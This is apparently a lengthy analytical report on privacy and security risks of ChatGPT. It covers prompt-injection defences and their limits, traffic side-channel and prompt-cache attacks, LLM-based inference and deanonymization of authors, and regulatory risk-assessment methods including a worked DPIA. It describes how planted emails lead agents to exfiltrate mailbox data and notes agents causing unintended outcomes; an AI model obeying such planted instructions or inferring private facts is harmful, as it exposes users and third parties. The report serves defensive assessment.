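| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Most attacks similar to those in training | Little, by OpenAI's measurements |
| Classifiers that screen incoming text | Crude or familiar attacks | Harmless messages blocked by mistake |
| Confirmation before an action | Actions that an attentive user would recognise as wrong | Interruptions, and no unattended work |
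| Restricted network access | Theft through the connections it blocks, even if the model is deceived | Live web access and some linked services |
| Separating data from instructions | Untrusted text choosing the agent's actions | Tasks whose steps depend on what a message says |

OpenAI relies heavily on training to make its models resist these attacks. GPT-Red is rewarded when its attack works, and the models it attacks are rewarded for resisting and finishing the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI found that this training did not affect the models' normal abilities. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But training cannot guarantee that a model will resist an attack unlike those it was trained on.

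A classifier is a separate program that tries to sort hostile text from harmless text before the model reads it. OpenAI says such systems don't usually catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. Radware's email, for example, looked like an office memo. Companies can also strip invisible text from emails, which would remove the white paragraph in the woman's inbox, but an attacker could write the same words in visible text.

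Confirmation prompts let the user stop an email or a purchase. In OpenAI's tests of office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases without instructions on when to ask for approval, and in 8.0% with them. Astra's figures were 3.4% and 3.0%, and the instructions did not reduce its data leaks. These tests used ambiguous tasks rather than planted instructions, so they don't measure how well confirmation stops an attacker. Confirmation is weaker if the model decides when to ask, since an attacker may get it to skip the prompt. Frequent warnings also teach people to click "yes" without reading.

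Restricting the agent to well-known sites can fail, as Tenable's use of Bing links shows. OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address with the woman's blood test results at the end would not be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT would have to ask her or try another page. In principle, an attacker could still publish a page for each letter and learn the data from the order in which ChatGPT opened them, unless OpenAI limits such patterns in some other way.

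OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode for personal accounts in June 2026. It restricts outgoing connections further, but OpenAI acknowledges that it disables or limits some useful features. Network restrictions also have to cover every connection. Check Point found a hidden channel out of the Linux environment where ChatGPT runs code, and a single malicious prompt was enough to send messages and uploaded files through it. OpenAI closed the channel on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

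SearchGPT was a partial attempt to separate data from instructions. It failed because ChatGPT still read SearchGPT's summary as ordinary text. In a stricter design, one model sees only the user's request and plans the steps, while another reads the untrusted page and cannot use any tools. Ordinary software passes the second model's answer, such as a date, to later steps without showing it to the planning model. An attacker could still supply a false date but could not add a step. Such an agent could not carry out a request like "do whatever my accountant's email asks", because the planning model would never see the email.

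### Whether layers of defence are enough

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people. Tenable likewise expected no systematic fix in the near future. OpenAI nevertheless thinks that several defences together can make the risk acceptable. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious requests instead of relying on the worker to catch every lie.

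There is good evidence that layered safeguards help. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's added safeguards cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. They helped less with the earlier Opus 4.6, where the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The Decoder objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise fraud but only OpenAI can repair its model. This objection is partly convincing when applied to OpenAI's advice to users, which includes keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible and giving it narrow tasks. It is less convincing when applied to refund limits, which the employer imposes and the customer never has to think about.

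The layered approach works best if at least one layer holds even when the model has been completely deceived. A network block meets that test, as does an approval step that only a person can switch off, but training and the model's own requests for confirmation don't. An agent that reads public pages without being logged in has access to little worth stealing, so the other layers are probably enough for it. An agent that reads a mailbox unattended and can write to anyone needs a stronger limit. Its owner could let it draft replies but have separate software restrict the recipients to a fixed list, although this would not stop an attacker who had broken into the account of someone on the list.

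## Private facts inferred from encrypted traffic and from ordinary text

Inference means working out a private fact from clues, such as the size of encrypted packets or a forum comment about a commute. In a leak, the information itself reaches a stranger, as when ChatGPT sends out an email or repeats a memorised phone number, whereas a stranger who infers a fact may get it wrong. Inference does not require access to the victim's account, so two-factor login does not prevent it.

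### Word lengths in an encrypted reply

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length. The encrypted text is as long as the original plus a small fixed overhead, which an eavesdropper can subtract. ChatGPT sends each reply as the model produces it, so if every token travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token from the packet sizes. A reply sent in one piece would reveal little.

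The software splits the sentence "I have a rash" into "I", " have", " a" and " rash", with each space attached to the word after it. These pieces have 1, 5, 2 and 5 characters. The lengths alone do not identify the sentence, because "I need a loan" produces the same pattern.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used language models to choose between such candidates. They trained two models on GPT-4's replies to turn sequences of token lengths back into English. One reconstructed the opening of a reply, which is the easiest part because chat assistants often begin with stock phrases. The other reconstructed each later sentence, using the guess for the previous sentence as context. After a sentence about how to apply itch cream, for example, the next might be about how often to use it.

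On 10,000 test replies, the attack recovered the topic of the opening, roughly the first sentence, 54.5% of the time and came very close to its actual wording 28.9% of the time. For whole replies, the rates were 38% and 5.5%. On traffic captured from the ChatGPT website, it recovered the topic of 36% to 38% of openings.

The researchers also defined success generously, counting a case in which the attack reconstructed a sentence about alcohol and liver function as one about alcohol and sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about drinking but got the health problem wrong.

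Weiss and colleagues recommended padding, which adds random text to each packet to disguise its size, and batching, which puts several tokens in one packet. Several providers adopted these measures, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective under current conditions.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested a less ambitious attack that can work even when packets contain several tokens. The two Microsoft researchers tested whether an eavesdropper could tell, without reconstructing any text, that someone was asking about the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 versions of the question, 100 times each, to 28 models from major providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes of the packets and the intervals between them.

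The overall score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of money-laundering questions that the classifier catches. A classifier that ranked every money-laundering question above every other question would get 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, including 98.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Scores for Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens at a time, were between 82% and 84%.

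A real eavesdropper would have to pick out the topic from far more unrelated conversations. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper who accepted finding only 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations would raise no false alarms.

That estimate rests on too few unrelated questions. Even if none of the 11,716 had set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a classifier that caught 20% of the target conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. But an eavesdropper could improve the results by collecting more training data or watching the same user for weeks.

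The eavesdropper only needs to observe the traffic. An internet provider can do this, and so can a government agency with access to the provider's network or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) also considers an attacker who has taken over a router.

### What padding and batching left

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

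Padding lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even this small drop matters a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, the classifier scored 93.4% for the same model without padding, and only 2.3% of the projected alarms were correct at 10% recall. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques, though better ones could bring it back. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested.

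Padding disguises the size of packets but not their timing. Many services use speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Predictable text then arrives in bursts, and *When Speculation Spills Secrets* describes how an eavesdropper can use these bursts to identify a user's question.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the protection also depends on how the user reaches the model. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chat apps padded and batched their replies. A company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's API can lose that protection, because its website may pass the text to the user one token at a time. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the topic of a conversation among ten medical topics or among ten legal topics, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

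| Service | How text reached the user | Medical topics identified | Legal topics identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o through the API | Usually two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Separate chatbot built on a GPT model | One token per packet | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | One token per packet | 98.2% | 92.9% |

The team then combined traffic analysis with language models to reconstruct conversations, and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each one. The attacker needs access to the same application in order to send it thousands of similar questions and record the traffic. A curious colleague could do that with a company's medical or legal assistant. The woman in Lyon is therefore probably safer from eavesdroppers on the ChatGPT website than she would be on a clinic's own chatbot.

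In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified a prompt's category from among six 76.7% of the time, and the model that answered it from among ten 97.7% of the time. They ran open models on their own server, so the results do not measure ChatGPT's defences. The categories were broad, such as mathematics or programming, and the study used only 60 different prompts.

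### Shared prompt caches

The delay before a reply starts can also reveal information about other users' prompts. A provider that caches the intermediate results from one prompt can start replying sooner to a later prompt that begins the same way. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

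Suppose a clinic's software starts every request with the same long template, followed by the patient's name and diagnosis. An attacker who knew the template could try different names and diagnoses until one got a fast response. Because the attacker has to guess the text first, this method is much better at confirming a suspicion than at discovering what a stranger wrote. Some caches also match prompts with a similar meaning, so the guess does not always have to be exact.

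*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 API providers in autumn 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, and investigates whether OpenRouter undoes this separation. If OpenRouter forwards all its customers' requests under its own credentials, a provider may treat the customers as one organisation with one cache.

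### Traits guessed from ordinary posts

Someone can also use a language model to infer private facts from text that people publish deliberately. In one example, a Reddit user complained about an intersection where they always got stuck "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could guess eight traits, including location, age, income and relationship status, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best result was 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. The researchers had no confirmed facts to check against, so "correct" means that the model agreed with their own careful reading of the profile. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal such details, so the rate for an average user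 is probably lower.

Removing names and places does not solve the problem, because much of the information is in slang, habits and local knowledge. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that a tool may delete a city's name but leave a landmark that only that city has. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs*, someone mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, the price of karak tea, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is probably between 28 and 33.

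*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had models guess people's personal traits from the advertisements they saw online instead of their writing. The models were much better than human annotators at guessing employment and education, but both models and annotators had difficulty with income. For age, Google's Gemini chose the right bracket 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common bracket.

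A chat service has far more information from which to infer private facts about a user than a forum does. A ChatGPT user may never mention an illness but ask about its medicines, their side effects and how to explain an absence to an employer. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes such inferences as both central to personalisation and a privacy risk. An inference that helps ChatGPT give a relevant answer could also reveal the illness to anyone who sees the memory summary.

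### Naming anonymous authors

With enough inferred traits, an attacker may be able to name the person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the others. The process cost between $1 and $4 per person.

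People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so the success rate for careful users would be lower. The rate also depends on how much a person writes. In a separate test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, the method matched the profiles of 3.1% of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

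*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest models can sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous text without a web search or a list of candidates. The study used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor any record of who wrote them had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55.5% of the reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%. The models had presumably learned the reviewers' writing styles and usual topics from their published work.

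Being identified from a piece of text is mainly a danger for people who have written a lot online. Fable identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2% for users with none. On recent public texts, Fable was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, so an attacker could act on those answers and ignore the rest.

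Rewriting a text with AI partly protects its author from being identified. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduced a standard score for identifying authors by 60% to 70% on blogs and reviews. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini disguise the style of their texts, identification fell from about 41% to 15% for one set of private reviews. But for research papers it fell only from 35% to 31% with Claude Opus 5.5, probably because the subject and argument also point to the author.

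The companies could train their models to refuse requests to infer private facts. Fable refused or failed to answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the API. Refusals would be less effective against the agent that Lermen and colleagues built, because it summarises, searches and compares, which are all ordinary tasks.

### Whether people could do the same

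A careful person could make many of these guesses. Staab and colleagues made them by hand to check their models, and Lermen and colleagues say their system relied on clues a skilled investigator would recognise. Someone could therefore argue that the privacy loss happened when the user posted the comment, and that the model only read what was already public.

Most people were protected because nobody would spend the time to infer private facts about them. Staab's team took about 112 hours to label 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each. They estimate that a model is 240 times faster, or about 3 seconds per profile. Labelling a million profiles would take one person more than a century of full-time work. A model would need about 900 hours, and an attacker running 40 requests at once could finish in a day. An employer who would never hire an investigator to find out which employees criticise the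 company anonymously might pay a few dollars per employee to have a model do it.

The claim that people can do the same is also doubtful for the newest results. Desai and colleagues did not test human readers, but it is hard to imagine one who could identify who wrote each of more than 8,000 reviews from its text alone.

The objection is more convincing for someone who already has a determined enemy. A stalker willing to spend weeks on one person could always have read every post and followed every clue, so a model mainly saves time. For everyone else, easy guessing also brings a risk of false accusation. If an attacker named 10,000 people with the 90% precision of Lermen's agent, about 1,000 of them would be blamed for posts they had not written.

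## How the risks are assessed

A firm deciding whether to let its staff use ChatGPT needs to know how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. Most published evidence shows only whether a particular attack can work.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Systematic reviews and surveys collect published research. Systematic reviewers search academic databases with fixed terms and state which papers they will include, so that others can repeat the search. Surveys are less strict. Both help identify the kinds of attack that exist, but they are weak evidence of how common or current the attacks are. Researchers seldom publish attacks that failed, and a review may include attacks that no longer work. For example, any review of ChatGPT's privacy should cover the token-length attack by Weiss and colleagues, although ChatGPT now pads and batches its replies.

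Incident records cover only real-world failures that someone noticed and reported. People readily noticed when thousands of chats appeared in Google search results. In a theft like the one Radware demonstrated, the data leaves from OpenAI's servers and the victim sees nothing, so it could easily go unrecorded.

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. If the company confirms and repairs the flaw, that is strong evidence that it existed, but not that a criminal ever used it. The number of reports also depends on how much the company pays and how many people are looking, so a rise may only mean that researchers are searching harder. Reviewers can also wrongly reject a report, as they did at first with Uzonyi's.

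Benchmarks measure the share of attack attempts that succeed, but the tester chooses the attempts. The 0.21% success rate for GPT-6 Astra, for example, covers only attacks by OpenAI's own GPT-Red. Estimating a mailbox's yearly risk from that figure would require knowing how many of the emails it receives are attacks and how good those attacks are.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add others, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, which OpenAI has for its business products, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 occasions when an employee opened customer data and check that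 someone had approved each one. These checks provide good evidence about staff access, but they do not test whether ChatGPT will follow instructions hidden in an email.

In a legal risk assessment, an organisation describes what it plans to do with people's data and predicts what could go wrong for them. This is the only method in this group that includes checking whether the organisation needs the data at all, but its predictions depend on the quality of the evidence and judgement used.

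### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2026) published its current list for applications built on language models in August. The list is meant for developers and security teams, who check whether each of its ten failures could happen in their own product.

| Rank | Risk | What it means |
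|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The model follows instructions planted in what it reads |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | A component or supplier is faulty or compromised |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data a model learns from |
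| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Heavy use runs up costs or overloads the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | People rely on false output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A user gets the model to repeat text it should keep hidden |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the index used to search documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

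OWASP's ranking of security risks for LLM applications used to be based only on practitioners' judgement. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full list. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to the security company ReversingLabs, 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The ranking is still based mainly on a community vote, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

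Prompt injection came first again, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few cases were recorded. Practitioners may overrate the risk because the demonstrations are vivid. The records may also miss most cases, since a successful theft can leave the victim with nothing to report. OWASP's data are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right. The project leaders, quoted by Invicti, wrote that they learned more from where the vote and the records disagreed than from where they agreed.

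The evidence for excessive agency is firmer. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, whose researchers found AgentForger, said the vote and the records agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sponsors the project and has a commercial interest in agent security, but the incident data also support the ranking. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the risk rose to third place because applications are giving models more tools.

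The list has two gaps for an organisation that uses ChatGPT. It ranks risks for language model applications in general, but excessive agency, for example, matters far more to a firm that links every mailbox to ChatGPT than to one that links no accounts. It also covers security failures, but much of what worries ChatGPT's users can happen while every security control is working. Contractors can read chats, and a court can order OpenAI to hand them over.

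### The report commissioned by the EDPB

Isabel Barberá's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) starts its risk assessment with the people whose data a system uses. The EDPB (2025) commissioned the report from Barberá, an outside expert, at the request of Croatia's supervisory authority. Its views are hers and do not bind any regulator.

The method is for companies that build language models and companies that use them. The assessor traces where personal data go in the system, identifies what could go wrong, and rates the likelihood and severity of each risk on four-level scales. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risks and judges the risk that remains. The law firm Morais Leitão highlights the recommendations for audits, incident response procedures, and an up-to-date register of known risks.

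Barberá works through three examples: a customer service chatbot, a system that monitors students' progress, and an assistant that manages travel and schedules. The travel assistant is closest to ChatGPT with a linked mailbox. The report dates from April 2025, before Radware found ShadowLeak and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU, so a firm that uses the report today has to add the attacks discovered since. Assessors using a four-level scale also have to judge for themselves how likely an attack is, so two careful people could choose different levels for the same mailbox.

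Other public bodies have published similar guidance. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) is an expert report for the Council of Europe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* in November 2025. In November 2026 the European Commission published a method for EU-funded researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the method rates likelihood and severity separately for each fundamental right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible, because an average could make a grave threat to privacy look moderate when the other rights are safe.

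### The data protection impact assessment

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the only one of these methods that the GDPR makes compulsory, for high-risk processing. The controller writes it before the processing starts and must ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice. Under Article 35, the DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to reduce them.

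A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers only harm to people that arises from the processing of their personal data. The source code that Samsung's engineers pasted into ChatGPT would barely feature in one, however valuable it was to Samsung. A firm therefore needs a separate assessment for its trade secrets.

The controller also judges its own plan, largely from its supplier's documents. A customer can read OpenAI's security papers but can't inspect its servers. Regulators can ask OpenAI for more evidence. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), OpenAI told the Irish regulator in February 2025 that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The DPC read OpenAI's DPIA and asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the agent, to see the safeguards OpenAI had described.

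The DPC found that OpenAI needed to explain the agent better to users. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of a help article, linked to it from the introduction that new users see, and added a notice about the importance of monitoring the agent. These examples from the DPC all concern information for users, and none measures how well the agent resists planted instructions. A review of this kind is also not an approval. In its account of Meta's AI training, the DPC says that it has not approved the use of data or found it compliant, "as with all its engagements".

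Regulators can fine organisations for an inadequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026) reports that Spain's authority fined FC Barcelona €500,000 over its assessment of facial recognition and voice recording in a digital census of members.

### What the Irish regulator found

The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that while supervising AI from 2021 to 2025, it dealt with companies, including OpenAI, on about 180 AI products and services and read thousands of pages of their risk assessments and other documents. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

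The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the procedure as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Its aim is to find significant risks before a product launches. According to figures that deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan gave in May, reported in Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI made up a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers. Generative AI made up 79% of that quarter, or about a fifth of all dealings.

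The most common fault was that companies did not properly inform the people whose data they used. In *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, Woollacott (2026) reports that 72% of the supervision team's "decisions" involved transparency. The figure probably refers to issues cited in recommendations, which is what the DPC's own charts count. Some notices were hard to find, and others were not written for users or covered features that people did not use. Some companies deliberately withheld information, for example to keep fraudsters from learning how a detection system worked. The DPC told them that explaining afterwards does not replace the duty to explain beforehand.

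The annual report gives examples of such faults. Etsy, the online marketplace, had to state in its privacy policy how long it keeps customers' conversations with its chatbot. After the DPC objected to LinkedIn's plan to train AI on its members' data, LinkedIn used data from a shorter period than planned and added filters for sensitive material, such as trade union content.

The DPC also reviewed supermarkets and convenience stores in 2025, though not specifically for their use of AI. One retailer had based its record of how it used personal data on a British template that did not fit its Irish operations. A small firm could make the same mistake by downloading a ready-made DPIA for ChatGPT.

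The 72% covers only products discussed with the DPC, which deals mainly with large companies, and either the companies or the DPC chose those products. It is therefore not the share of all AI products that break the law. The figure is a good guide to what a regulator will look for first, but it doesn't reliably show how often data leaks, because unclear notices are much easier to find by reading documents than a fault in an agent.

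### A worked assessment for a firm of 200 people

Suppose an accounting firm with 200 employees has ChatGPT Enterprise and wants to link all their mailboxes to it. ChatGPT would summarise emails, draft replies and send some of them unattended. The numbers and ratings in this example illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real firm.

Kadlecová points out in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively* that the GDPR's requirements depend on what an organisation does with a tool. The firm should therefore assess summarising separately from sending, which is the riskier use. According to the DPO Centre, the Dutch data protection authority warned organisations in February 2026 against using autonomous AI agents.

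The firm's mailboxes hold 20,000 messages each, or 4 million in total, exchanged with 30,000 people outside the firm. If 1% contain special category data, such as details of someone's health, that is 40,000 messages. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) warned on 4 December that people who write to someone with a linked mailbox are unlikely to know that an agent may read their messages. The firm's assessment has to cover those 30,000 people as well as its employees.

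**Necessity.** If employees mostly want summaries of long discussions, they could paste in one discussion at a time, which would give ChatGPT a few dozen messages instead of 20,000. The firm should link the mailboxes only if it can say what employees need that this alternative doesn't provide.

**Threats.** The firm lists what could go wrong and rates each threat before and after its controls.

| Threat (illustrative ratings) | Likelihood | Severity | Controls | Remaining risk |
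|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the agent send messages to a thief | Very high | High | Separate software allows only approved recipients; ChatGPT cannot open old mail | Medium |
| A thief logs in as an employee | Medium | High | Passkeys; ending all sessions after an infection | Low |
| The agent sends a reply to the wrong client | High | Medium | Separate software lets unattended replies go only to the sender of the email being answered | Low |
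| An administrator reads chats without good reason | Medium | Medium | Two named administrators; a log of their access | Low |
| One of OpenAI's suppliers loses staff contact details | Medium | Low | Training against phishing | Low |

When a firm links ChatGPT to employee mailboxes, the assessment should count only the risk that the link adds, such as a second login that opens the same mail. A thief with an employee's password could read the mailbox even if the firm didn't use ChatGPT.

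**Likelihood.** The firm assumes that 200 planted emails will reach its agents in a year and that each has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, all 200 fail with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.134 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

A risk that looks negligible for one email is therefore likely to materialise within the year, and the average number of successes is two.

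But the attempts may not be independent. If an attacker sends one email to all 200 employees, the same model with the same settings processes every copy. In the extreme case, the email fools either all the agents or none. The chance of any theft would then be 1%, but a successful attack would expose all 200 mailboxes. The average would still be two stolen mailboxes a year, although the firm would face a rare large loss instead of frequent smaller ones.

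Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without added safeguards show that the formula can be far wrong. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some situations evidently resist repeated attacks that work elsewhere. The risk can also be higher than the formula predicts, because an attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts. The firm should treat 87% as the result of one assumption and plan for a single email that works on everyone.

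If the list of approved recipients stops data from being sent out in nine out of ten successful deceptions, each email has a 0.1% chance of causing a theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year of 200 emails then falls from 87% to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. This is less than a tenfold reduction because 87% was already close to the maximum. The average number of thefts per year does fall tenfold, from 2 to 0.2.

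Limiting what the agent can reach would also reduce the severity. If a mailbox holds 20,000 messages from the past five years and the firm moves those older than a month to an archive that ChatGPT cannot open, a theft would expose about 330 messages instead of 20,000. The smaller mailbox protects people even if the estimates of likelihood are wrong.

The firm should judge its plan's remaining risk by the worst row in the table, because four low risks do not offset a medium one. A planted email could still reach an approved client whose account a criminal controls. The managers could accept that risk, or let ChatGPT draft replies but not send them, which would give up the unattended work they wanted. They should record who made the decision and repeat the assessment when OpenAI changes the model or the firm links another account.

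### Why demonstrations do not give a rate of harm

A rate of harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed, over a stated period. A demonstration provides neither number. Parameter read chats in its own test accounts, which proves that the flaw was real and serious, but does not show how many people, if any, criminals had used it against.

Press reports describe real cases, but journalists choose them because they are new or shocking, so a hundred routine thefts from linked mailboxes might get less coverage than one clever attack. Even when a company publishes an exact count, outsiders may be unable to calculate the rate. OpenAI reported 53 instances of its agents posting users' images, but not how many images the agents had handled.

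OpenAI could provide much better data. It knows how many sessions used a linked account, and an outside auditor could check the logs of a random sample of them for private data sent anywhere the user had not intended. The sample would have to be large. If 3,000 sessions contained no leak, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000, the upper 95% confidence limit. At five sessions per employee per working day, the accounting firm would have about 220,000 sessions a year, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 220 leaks a year.

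The auditor would also have to estimate how many thefts OpenAI's monitoring misses, for example by running harmless test attacks and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 60 out of 100 tests and has also found 30 real thefts, the true number of thefts is probably about 50, assuming real thefts are as easy to spot as the tests. They are probably harder to spot, so the true number could be higher.

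Counting leaks would not show how they affected people. Measuring those effects would require following up victims to find out how many lost money, a job or a relationship, and comparing them with similar people whose data had not leaked. Breach notifications could be a starting point if regulators published them by product and cause.

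## Whether a model contains personal data, and the rights that depend on it

If one of OpenAI's databases contains a woman's phone number, she can ask the company to show, correct or delete it. European regulators disagree about whether she can do the same when a model has memorised the number. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, a German state regulator, concluded that a language model stores no personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) declined to give a general answer.

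If a model's weights contain personal data, a company that only stores a copy of the model is processing that data under the GDPR. It needs a legal basis and has to respond when the people concerned exercise their rights. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR still applies to the training and to users' conversations, but not to the model itself.

### Hamburg's argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, begins its argument with tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's software splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller lied) into "M", "ia", " Mü", "ller", " hat", " gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these pieces is about Mia Müller, and "gel" can also begin "gelb" (yellow). The model converts every piece into a number before using it.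 It therefore has no record with her name in it.

The commissioner also argues that the weights do not describe a person, because they hold only correlations. For example, "Mü" is followed more often by "ller", which makes the surname "Müller", than by "he", which makes "Mühe" (effort). In the commissioner's view, this is a fact about the German language. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the commissioner argues that these point to a particular person or that person's property, while tokens and correlations do not. Denmark's regulator had already compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data even when it is compiled from personal data.

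Researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from models, but the commissioner argues that this does not show that models contain personal data. Under the Court's earlier rulings, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means, without disproportionate time, cost and labour. The commissioner adds that attacking a model takes expertise that most people lack, and that attackers need the training data to tell a memorised detail from an invented one. Nasr and colleagues spent only $200 on queries to ChatGPT, but the commissioner points out that this figure excludes their own work and the comparison with nine terabytes of web text. Defeating a model's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

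The commissioner concludes that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The commissioner also concludes that a company may use a model that its developer trained unlawfully, because only the developer is responsible for the training.

### The EDPB's test

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, concludes that this is not always the case. Models built to supply personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Other models may still hold personal data from the training text "absorbed" in their weights, so regulators have to examine each model.

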